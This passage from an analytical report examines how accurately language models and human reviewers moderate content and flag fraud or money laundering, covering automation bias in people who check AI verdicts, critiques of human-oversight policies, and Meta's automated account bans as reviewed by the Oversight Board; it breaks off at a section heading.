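Someone who quotes a racist insult to condemn it uses the same words as the person who wrote it. Tonneau and colleagues examined the tweets that trained classifiers scored as most hateful and found that some only quoted or mentioned hate. A larger group, 38% of the top-scoring 0.5%, was offensive but not hateful. These findings concern the older classifiers, so they don't show how often GPT-5.1 makes the same mistakes.

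*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on separate moderation criteria. On one criterion, most errors were wrongful flags, which the paper attributes to overreaction to surface features of the text. Another criterion depends on whether the author endorses what the text expresses, which is what separates condemnation from hate. On that criterion, models mostly missed violations in some datasets and mostly overflagged in others. A small check of the test labels found lower agreement on this criterion, so some apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements.

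Human moderators find these posts hard too. Cinoo Lee and others report, in a 2024 article that Tonneau and colleagues cite, that both people and machines silence users who share their encounters with racism.

In *Moderating Harm*, Claude's wrongful flags were often for sarcasm, friendly insults and exaggerated criticism, which are also common in satire. GPT's were often for emotional language and comments about mental health. GPT's errors are worrying because removing someone's account of their own depression could do more harm than removing a joke.

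Models can also miss hate that contains no offensive words. One of Hu's test items is a plainly worded statement that public schools should exclude disabled children. Gemma 2 9B flagged it, but OLMo 2 7B, which rarely flags content wrongly, did not.

Performance varies widely by language. The models in the Twitter study did particularly badly in non-European languages, and they did worse in English than in several other European languages, even though more resources are available for English. Levi and colleagues also report poorer results outside English. All six of their models put a Japanese video about caffeine addiction in the category for drugs, alcohol and tobacco. Ambiguous words also caused errors in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama flagged a video called "grass dealer", which was about a lawn care company.

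A single error rate for a language can hide a higher rate for one of its dialects. Suppose 5% of harmless posts are in a dialect, and a model wrongly flags 5% of those but only 1% of the rest. Its overall rate is 1.2%, close to the 1% for other posts, even though it wrongly flags posts in the dialect five times as often. To detect this, researchers need enough harmless posts in each dialect and annotators who speak it. Even then, the labels may be less reliable for some groups. In the Twitter study's English-speaking countries, agreement between annotators was 0.64 for the United States and 0.63 for India, but 0.53 for Nigeria and 0.51 for Kenya.

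### The defence that people also make mistakes

Defenders of automatic moderation can fairly argue that a model should be compared with human moderators, who also make mistakes, rather than with perfection. Moderators get tired, misread policies and disagree with each other. On this view, a model that makes no more mistakes than the moderators it replaces is good enough, and a much cheaper one might be acceptable even if it makes a few more.

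The video study is the best test of this argument here, because it compares the errors of people and models on the same videos. The professional reviewers made about 38 errors, while Gemini 2.0 Flash made about 173 and GPT-4o about 190, or four to five times as many. The models were cheaper, though. Reviewing the videos cost $974 with people, $56 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $28 with its smaller version, Flash-Lite.

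The human score may be too high, because the reviewers also supplied the labels and their score depends on how often the senior colleague overruled them. If the colleague knew their decisions and tended to accept them, some mistakes would have gone uncounted. A reviewer misjudged at least one video that the models got right. It featured Dexter, a fictional serial killer, and every model correctly put it in the category for death and injury. Still, uncounted mistakes would have to be very common to account for the whole gap between the reviewers' score and the models'.

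The defence is stronger if the comparison is with what platforms do in practice rather than with careful reviewers. Tonneau and colleagues found that 80% of the hateful tweets in their sample were still online five months after they were posted. Tweets that all three annotators had called hateful were no more likely to be gone than the others. Many of the tweets may never have reached a moderator, so this doesn't show that moderators judged them badly.

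That makes using the model to filter videos for human reviewers more attractive than using it to replace them. If people had reviewed only the videos that Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged, they would have watched about 960 of the 1,500, and the model would have filtered out about 19 risky ones. On a live platform, where most videos are harmless, reviewers could skip a larger share.

Tonneau and colleagues simulated a similar arrangement, in which classifier scores and early engagement determined which tweets were reviewed, and three moderators judged each one. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, this would have prevented about a quarter of users' exposure to hate, averaged across six languages. Preventing 80% of this exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for similar results,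 partly because detection was worse and partly because there were more tweets. Tonneau and colleagues assumed that moderators recognise hate, but the annotators' disagreements suggest that moderators would often disagree too.

### Scam reviews with Gemini Ultra

In an early Google study of fraud, *Enhancing Trust and Safety in Digital Payments*, Dahiphale, Madiraju and colleagues (2024) looked at Google Pay in India, where software blocks the most obvious scams and people review less certain cases. They gave an early version of Gemini Ultra details of each transaction and asked for reasons to suspect it, reasons to trust it and a verdict. They report 93.33% accuracy for its verdicts and 89% for its reasons.

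The test had only about 40 transactions, chosen because human reviewers had written high-quality notes on them. The reported 93.33% can't be a score out of exactly 40, but it could be 28 out of 30 or 42 out of 45. With a sample of about 40, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 80% to 98%. The paper doesn't state what share of the transactions were scams, so readers can't tell how well a program that always gave the same verdict would have done.

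The 89% figure covers more than 300 reasons. In 57% of cases the model's reason matched the reviewers' notes, and in 32% it gave a new one that the evaluators accepted. About 6% were incorrect, 4% were reasons the model missed, and fewer than 1% were irrelevant or nonsensical. The new reasons didn't make the verdicts more accurate, but they reduced the time reviewers spent. Since the test used the reviewers' own work as the standard, it couldn't show whether the model made fewer mistakes than they did.

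A separate experiment in the same paper is more informative about wrongful flags. Dahiphale and colleagues trained smaller Gemini models on up to 4 million transactions and tested them on transactions the models hadn't seen. Overall recall was 86% and precision 30%. At those rates, a classifier would catch 86 of every 100 scams and wrongly flag about 200 honest transactions.

The classifier wrongly flagged 198 honest transactions for every 100 scams in the test set, so scams made up at most about a third of the set. Dahiphale and colleagues defend the low precision by arguing that missing a scam is worse than an extra review, and that human experts catch the wrongful flags later. That argument is reasonable if reviewers have time to examine more than two honest transactions for every scam, and if nobody blocks a payment before the review.

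### Card fraud investigations

Shuster, Zaloof and colleagues (2025), in *FAA Framework*, had a language model investigate suspicious card payments step by step instead of judging them from a short description. At each step, the model plans what to check, writes code to search the transaction records, draws a chart and interprets it. For example, if a payment was made 500 miles from the cardholder's home, the model might map the week's other purchases to see whether the cardholder was travelling. When it finds nothing else worth checking, it writes a report. Investigations took about seven steps on average.

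A later version of the paper, *FIA Framework*, uses GPT-5 mini and gives fuller results. It tests the method on a sample of 250 frauds and 250 honest payments from each of two artificial datasets. In the first sample, the model caught 246 frauds and wrongly flagged 6 honest payments. In the second, it caught 248 and wrongly flagged 3.

Frauds made up half of each sample but only 0.5% and 0.1% of the full datasets. If the model made errors at the same rates on all the payments, its precision would fall from 98% to about 18% in the first dataset, and from 99% to about 9% in the second. Shuster and colleagues don't propose running it on every payment, partly because each investigation is expensive. They also acknowledge that the balanced sample isn't directly comparable with the full test sets they used to evaluate conventional fraud detectors.

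Their more convincing experiment used a language model to help a conventional detector on about half a million payments. The language model examined only the 1,500 payments the detector was least certain about. Recall rose from 68% to 74% in one dataset and from 69% to 79% in the other, and the combined system wrongly flagged only about 4 in every 100,000 honest payments. This is a real improvement at a realistic fraud rate, but the system still missed 26% of frauds in the first dataset and 21% in the second.

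Shuster and colleagues didn't compare the model with human fraud analysts. They also had no fraud expert to judge the reports, so two other language models, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the evidence. Both rated all of it relevant, but the JudgeBench results showed that language models can be confident and wrong about someone else's reasoning.

The artificial data may also have made the task easier. In one dataset, the word "fraud" appeared in merchants' names, and the researchers had to remove it before the test. The program that generated the frauds could also have left less obvious traces, and a model that learned to spot those wouldn't necessarily spot real fraud.

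### Money laundering alerts

Banks use fixed rules to generate money laundering alerts, such as an alert for every cash deposit above a certain size, and analysts then decide which ones to escalate. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested whether a language model could make that choice. Its main measure, the F1 score, combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The rules had a recall of 78% but a precision of only 18%, which gives an F1 of 0.29. For every alert that deserved escalation, they produced between four and five that didn't. These figures mean that at most about 22% of the test cases were suspicious, and the share would be that high only if the rules had flagged every innocent case.

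A language model that saw only the limited information in the alert scored 0.41, better than the rules but worse than two conventional trained models. The one that used tabular data scored 0.51, and the one that also used the relationships between accounts scored 0.56. The best system combined a language model with evidence retrieved for each case. These results suggest that much of the benefit comes from giving the model the right records, and that replacing a good conventional classifier with a prompted language model could make a bank's results worse.

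The paper also tested whether the system would report uncertainty instead of inventing facts when the evidence was incomplete or mildly conflicting. This matters in money laundering work because analysts often have to decide without knowing where the money came from. A "suspicious" verdict is a judgment about whether to escalate a case, so a model can match every such verdict without identifying anyone proven to have laundered money.

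### Why good test results may not last in live use

Precision depends on how common risky videos are. If 1% of videos were risky instead of 55%, and error rates stayed the same, Gemini 2.0 Flash's precision would fall from 84% to about 4%. The professional reviewers' precision would fall from 98% to about a third, so their low rate of wrongful flags would matter far more than it does in the test.

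Error rates measured on test sets may not hold in live traffic, which contains a different mix of harmless items. Tonneau and colleagues found that tweets that were offensive but not hateful, which classifiers most often got wrong, were far more common in ordinary Twitter traffic than in curated test sets. A fraud test made up of clear scams and routine purchases would have a similar flaw because it would omit unusual but honest payments, such as a family's first transfer to a foreign hospital.

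Choosing well-documented cases can also make a test easier, because investigators write the clearest notes when the evidence points one way. Shuster and colleagues found that, among the payments they examined, the 500 closest to their detector's threshold needed more investigation than the 500 furthest from it. In one dataset, the closest payments took an average of 10.4 steps to investigate, compared with 8.3 for the furthest. A test that leaves out such borderline cases will overstate how well a model handles the cases people most need help with.

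Behaviour also changes over time. Dahiphale and colleagues trained models on payments from April and May or from July and August, then tested them on payments from November, and performance held up. This is encouraging, but the test covers only a few months, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may need constant updating as scams change. People who want to avoid detection also adapt once they learn what a system catches.

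A live model may lack information that would settle a case. Gemini Ultra saw only 12 fields of data about each transaction, and the video models saw only the first minute. A moderator can watch the rest of a video, and a bank analyst can phone the customer. If the people who labeled the test cases had only the same information as the model, the test won't reveal the mistakes that the missing information causes.

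Labels taken from earlier investigations are also unreliable, because a model that repeats the analysts' mistakes will look accurate, as in the bank example.

Live data can provide a better test. Shuster and colleagues note that real alert systems routinely send some randomly chosen transactions to analysts, regardless of risk score. A bank could test a new model on those transactions, as long as the analysts investigate each one before seeing the model's output.

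## Experiments on people who review a machine's verdict

An operator who doesn't want a language model to act alone usually has a person review its verdicts. This helps only if the reviewer notices when the model is wrong, and automation bias makes that less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

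### Acting on a wrong flag and missing what the machine missed

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and omission errors, in which they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. A bank analyst who confirms a flag on an honest payment makes a commission error. She makes an omission error if she overlooks a fraud elsewhere in the same customer's records because the model didn't flag it. A reviewer who receives only flagged cases can clear innocent people but has little chance of finding what the model missed.

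Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it among doctors using decision-support software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises, combined studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an early example of omission errors in cancer screening, where wrong prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had found without it.

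### Wrong advice to doctors

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had made up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
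|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion, so part of each drop may come from losing the help of a correct one.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a similar trial from 2025 with a real language model. In Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who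 got error-free advice. If the errors affected scores only on the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 23 points. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

This trial had no unaided group either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that compared AI advice with a baseline. Correct advice made correct decisions far more likely, and incorrect advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

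Some of this may have little to do with machines. Gaube and colleagues, whose work is also discussed in *Source-Dependent Deference*, gave people advice written by humans and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made people less accurate whichever label it had. A colleague's wrong opinion might therefore mislead a reviewer as badly as a machine's, though a colleague wouldn't give the same wrong opinion to every reviewer in the organisation.

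### When a wrong answer comes with citations

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians on 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks or case reports. They judged whether the citations supported the model's answer, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

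How they reacted to the model depended heavily on what they thought of its citations.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted the model's correct answer when their own was wrong | Kept their own correct answer when the model's was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians were sensible to pay attention to the citations. On questions that three of them rated, the model was right 93% of the time when a majority found a supporting citation and 66% of the time when a majority didn't. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians who had been right abandoned their own answer in 15 of 23 cases.

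The experiment doesn't prove that the citations caused this. A physician who already found the model's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The right-hand column also includes only 48 decisions.

### Reporting illegal posts and checking facts

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, ran an experiment closer to content moderation. They analysed results from 450 people in Germany who looked through a simulated social media feed containing two illegal posts and chose which provision of German law each post broke. One group had no help, a second saw a single suggested provision with a short reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. In both assisted groups, the advice was correct for one post and wrong for the other.

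When the advice was wrong, 46% of people with a single suggestion chose the correct provision, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments on both sides. When the advice was correct, the figures were 87% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw the arguments took longer, a median of 236 seconds compared with 204.

When the AI erred, it pointed both groups to the same wrong provision, and the for-and-against version gave that provision the stronger arguments. But that version didn't preselect an answer, which alone may explain some of the improvement. Nearly right suggestions did more harm than plainly irrelevant ones. Sekwenz and colleagues excluded some participants for reporting harmless posts, so their results provide little evidence about whether advice leads people to flag innocent users.

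In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied what happens when people receive the cases a model is least sure about. They had online workers check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and individual workers judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the workers was right 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

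Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of AI assistance on these difficult sentences. The best kind showed workers the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. Where the AI's hidden verdict was right, this raised workers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, a difference that could be chance. When workers also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they reached 86% on the sentences it had judged correctly, but did significantly worse than unaided workers on the ones it got wrong. The interface had repeatedly warned them that the AI's output could mislead them.

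These effects changed with practice. In a later round, workers from the same pool did the task much better unaided, and showing them evidence no longer helped. Showing them the full output, including the verdict and confidence, now lowered their accuracy overall.

### People who reject sound advice

People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment didn't test omission errors. In the dermatology study, physicians rejected a correct answer in 61 of the 171 cases where it would have fixed their mistake.

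Reviewers can make a fair system's outcomes less fair by overriding it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some received advice from a conventional trained model that used gender and nationality, and others from a fair model that ignored both. The researchers told participants which model they had, but participants were equally likely to follow either. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and some participants overrode it in favor of their own discriminatory preferences.

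Other evidence is more favourable to human review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court judgments against defendants who hadn't responded met the legal requirements. They accepted some incorrect AI recommendations but caught most of them, and the gains from correct recommendations outweighed the losses from incorrect ones. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) found that crime analysts frequently checked AI suggestions against their traditional methods. In a trial in working clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign in physicians' notes that they had copied the model's assessments. This result is reassuring about ordinary use, but it doesn't show what physicians do when the model is wrong.

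The choice of participants may explain some of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by working fast. Studies of experts doing their usual work found weaker evidence or none. The mammogram experiment is an exception, since its radiologists were doing something close to their normal job.

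### What makes people rely on a verdict

A written reason can help or harm, depending on whether the reviewer can check it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the whole task. A statement that an account asked for gift cards in two named posts is easy to check because the reviewer can open the posts, while a statement that the account "shows a pattern of deceptive behaviour" is not. In crowdsourced experiments on claims about data, *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) found that links to the steps of the analysis made people more likely to believe correct claims and less likely to believe incorrect ones.

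Explanations that are harder to check have often failed to help. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations didn't remove the harm that biased AI advice did to clinicians' diagnoses. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), agreement with the AI's incorrect recommendations rose from 77% to 92% when participants saw which factors had influenced it, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that adding an analysis written by a language model did not significantly change accuracy or reliance.

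Confident wording probably increases reliance too, but the direct evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested. Jain and colleagues found that workers over-relied on a verdict shown with a confidence score, even though the scores for those sentences were low, never above 62%.

Time pressure may make mistakes larger without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), while correct advice fixed a wrong one in 29. The 7% rate was about the same with or without a time limit, but the errors were larger under time pressure. This comparison is tentative because the paper gives only descriptive statistics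 for it. None of these experiments isolates workload, though Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation suggests that people with more to attend to will check less.

The machine's error rate should matter as well, and it differs enormously between flagged and passed cases. In the earlier example of a million payments, 92% of the flags were wrong. An analyst would soon learn to expect false alarms, which *Trusting the Tool* identifies as a common reason people disregard automation, and she might start dismissing real frauds. Only about one in 9,900 of the passed payments was a fraud, so someone who checked 100 a day would find one roughly every 99 working days. Experiments in which a third or half of the advice is wrong can't show how alert people remain in a job like that.

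Forming a view before seeing the verdict also reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, but the protection is far from complete. The dermatology physicians all committed to an answer first, yet they gave up a correct one in 17 of the 48 cases where the model disagreed and was wrong. Nobody in that study saw the model's answer first, so it can't show how many more correct answers the physicians would otherwise have given up.

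### Ben Green's case against human oversight

Many governments consider an algorithm acceptable if there is "a human in the loop". Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition in some circumstances if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review".

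Green argues that policies requiring human oversight assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, while most of the research suggests that they can't do so reliably. The requirement also lets an agency adopt a faulty or controversial system by promising that a person will make the final decision, so the system avoids the scrutiny it would have faced alone. When the system harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the caseworker who approved the decision. Green concludes that human oversight gives a false sense of security and legitimises tools that governments perhaps shouldn't use at all.

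He wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and to give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the system.

One reply is that even poor review can be much better than none. In the fraud example, the reviewers who confirmed 30% of the wrongful flags still cleared about 7,000 honest payments. In several of the newer experiments, people caught most errors or improved on the machine. These results weaken Green's first claim but leave the second mostly intact, because a bank or agency could point to those same reviewers to defend a system whose flags are 92% wrong. Review protects people if the organisation would run the system even without human review as a justification, but if it would otherwise have abandoned the system, the promise of review has made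 things worse.

Institutional oversight also relies on human judgment, and the people who approve an algorithm would depend on evidence from the agency that wants to use it. Green could answer that they have time to examine a single system, whereas a caseworker may have hundreds of verdicts to review.

Some European critics accept his diagnosis but would keep individual review and require proof that it works. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a human doesn't ensure better outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability. In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Johannes Walter (2023) recommends testing human oversight for every high-risk use and giving reviewers feedback on their past decisions. A similar argument in The Parliament Magazine notes that child welfare experts in the UK did correct erroneous algorithmic advice. It also describes an experiment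 in which people failed to learn to ignore poor recommendations over several rounds, even when told how the algorithm worked. Practice without feedback on the outcomes may therefore not be enough.

### Designs that improve review

Several independent reviewers can be more accurate than one. When Jain and colleagues gave people the AI's evidence without its verdict, individuals judged about 75% of the difficult sentences correctly, and a majority vote judged about 85% correctly. Combining those votes with the AI's verdicts on the easier sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, from 87.7% for the AI alone. This design needs several people per case, but only for cases the AI is unsure about, and it misses the AI's confident errors.

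Warnings can help if they are specific to the case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which had errors planted in the advice. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues. The traffic light was based on the average rating from three other language models, so it would be green for any error that those models shared.

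An operator can measure its reviewers' attention by planting cases with known answers, as the researchers in the Twitter study did with their annotators. A bank could add payments it already knows were wrongly flagged to its analysts' queue. If the analysts confirmed 30% of those as fraud, the bank could correct the inflated precision in its records. With 3,897 of 10,890 flags confirmed, and assuming that analysts confirm every real fraud, the true number of frauds among the flags would be (3,897 − 0.3 × 10,890) / 0.7 = 900.

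That calculation needs many planted cases. If analysts confirm 30 out of only 100, the result is consistent with a true rate from about 22% to 40%, and the estimate of real frauds could be anything from zero to about 1,900. The planted payments must also look like ordinary ones, or analysts will take special care with them. To test for omission errors, the bank would have to plant frauds that the model had passed. None of the experiments described here measured whether planted cases also make reviewers more careful, though people probably check more when they know they may be checked themselves.

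### What laboratory tasks leave out

The participants in these experiments had little to lose. In the study of illegal posts, participants could earn at most £3.60, and nobody lost an account. Doctors judged written cases or stored images rather than patients in front of them. Real consequences might make reviewers more careful, or more afraid to contradict the machine.

Laboratory reviewers also had more time than many workplaces would allow. Workers in Jain and colleagues' main comparison of AI assistance checked about 14 sentences an hour. At that pace, reviewing the 10,890 flags in the fraud example would take about 770 hours. A target of 60 flags an hour would leave reviewers one minute for each, which is barely enough time to open the customer's records and not enough to call the customer.

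Reviewers also risk more blame for wrongly overruling the model than for wrongly agreeing with it. An analyst who confirms a wrongful flag has followed procedure, and the customer may never find out. If she clears a payment that turns out to be fraudulent, she is on record as having overruled the model. Even if she thinks a payment is 80% likely to be honest, confirming the flag may be safer for her. In interviews and workshops after the hiring and lending experiment, participants told Gaudeul and colleagues that they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. An experiment could measure the effect of blame by penalising some participants more heavily for mistakes they made by overruling the model.

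## Evidence from platforms that moderate accounts automatically

People wrongly banned from a social media platform can lose their business or reputation. Most of the public evidence about such bans concerns Meta. It comes from the company, from people who believe it banned them wrongly, and from the Oversight Board, a panel that Meta funds to review some of its decisions.

### Meta's figures for its new systems

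Meta gave some results from early tests when it announced its shift towards AI enforcement in March 2026. The new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta promised that it would deploy such systems only once they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and that people would keep "a key role" in the riskiest decisions, including appeals of disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

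In July, Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts gave the New York Times more modest figures. He claimed that the new tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises the newspaper's report. Both sets of figures may be right, since the March figure covers only sexual solicitation and the July figures apparently cover moderation more broadly. But Meta chose which category to publicise in March, so the July figures are probably a better guide to the tools' overall performance.

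Neither set includes a sample size, a definition of a mistake or an independent check. The definition affects what a lower mistake rate means. Suppose review teams remove 100 posts, 80 of them correctly, and a new system correctly removes 160. If a mistake is a wrongful removal and the rate falls from 20% to 8% of removals, the system makes about 14 mistakes, compared with the teams' 20. If Meta counts only removals it later reverses on appeal, the rate could fall simply because fewer people manage to appeal.

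A tool can make mistakes at a lower rate than people and still make more in total. If it makes 13% fewer mistakes per item but reviews three times as many items, it makes 2.6 times as many mistakes. Meta would also need to explain who decided which verdicts were right. If experts saw the AI's verdict before giving their own, they might have been too ready to agree with it.

Even a very accurate system could produce many wrongful bans. McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts every year, many of them for legitimate reasons. If Meta disabled 2 billion accounts and only one ban in 10,000 was wrong, it would disable 200,000 accounts by mistake. Thousands of users could therefore be right that Meta banned them unfairly, even if its tools are improving as it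 claims.

### The Oversight Board's first account ban

Until 2026, Meta's Oversight Board could review decisions about individual posts but not whole accounts. On 4 June it published its first decision on a disabled account, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it, and a third made an abusive sexual accusation against her. Meta also submitted a post with an anti-gay slur and another that showed a photograph of a couple who appeared to be having oral sex and called for their deportation.

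The Board upheld the ban because of the two threats and agreed that all five posts broke Meta's rules. But Meta had picked the case, and the ban was fairly easy to justify, so the decision is almost no evidence of how often Meta's bans are right. The Board warned against treating its decision as a general endorsement.

The public comments suggest a much less satisfactory system. The Oversight Board accepted comments for two weeks, and more than 750 met its terms (*Public Comments Portal*, 2026). Most came from users who didn't understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others blamed strangers who had taken over their accounts. Many believed that no person had reviewed the decision, even on appeal, and some said they were rejected within moments.

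People chose whether to comment, and those with a grievance had the most reason to, so the number of comments can't be turned into an error rate. The Board itself calls many of these experiences anecdotal. The comments are better evidence of how well Meta explained its decisions than of whether those decisions were correct. Someone who broke the rules has a reason to deny it, but any user, guilty or not, can report that Meta never told him which post it objected to.

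The Board's own reading of the rules supports the complaints about clarity. Meta states on one page that five strikes may lead to a 30-day block on creating content, and on another that the threshold is ten. A strike is a mark against an account for breaking a rule, and it expires after a year. Meta also told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its content rules. It only stops them from broadcasting live, which accounts with 1,000 followers or fewer already can't do. The next penalty is a permanent ban, so a wrongful flag can do far more harm than it would if Meta used a short suspension first.

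### The threats that Meta missed

In the same case, Meta failed to review either of the bullseye posts promptly. It acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, who had to escalate her complaints twice. After the first complaint, Meta removed the sexual accusation and gave the account a strike, but left the threats online. After the second, it found the threats and disabled the account. The Board points out that a user without such connections would have had no recourse.

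Meta had already restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, and had quickly removed the slur and the photograph. According to Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the five posts dated from December 2024 to July 2025. The Board's decision doesn't establish why the threats stayed up. Software may have scored the images as harmless, or a report may never have reached a reviewer.

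One possible cause is that Meta reviews a reported account by looking at its profile picture, name, history of strikes and "a limited number of recent posts". A human or model reviewer can't notice a threat in a post outside that selection. If the journalist hadn't known anyone at Meta, the company's figures on violations caught would not have included this miss.

### The Board's principles and Meta's response

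Because the case was a pilot, the Board set out principles for Meta and other platforms instead of making formal recommendations. Under these principles, platforms should publish clear rules and penalties, tell users which rule they broke and whether automation played a part, and keep that explanation available after a ban. They should also share information about accounts that make credible threats of violence.

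The Board argues that putting the same information through the same automated process again isn't an effective way to review an appeal. It wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing and companies to prioritise human review of "edge cases", especially when a single violation leads to a ban. But if a company uses its model's confidence to find edge cases, reviewers won't see the errors the model makes with high confidence.

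The Board also wants platforms to publish the number of accounts they disable, the rules behind the bans, and how many bans followed government requests or led to a police referral. These figures would be useful, but they wouldn't show how many bans were wrong. The list doesn't include the number of appeals or the share that succeed.

Meta welcomed the decision and promised "initial responses" after a review, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. WMAR-2 News, a Baltimore television station, reported that Meta had 60 days to respond formally, which would put the deadline in early August. But the Board had made no formal recommendations, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, so it isn't clear what Meta had to answer. It is also unclear whether Meta has published the promised responses.

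The Oversight Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases. *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes one that the Board announced in December 2026. Meta had banned an Instagram account whose profile picture showed Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders and whose name included a racial slur. The account had posted nothing else. A human reviewer judged the picture after two users reported the account, so not every ban can be attributed to AI. The user didn't appeal, so Meta's appeal statistics won't include this ban, whatever the Board decides.

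### Accounts disabled over alleged child exploitation

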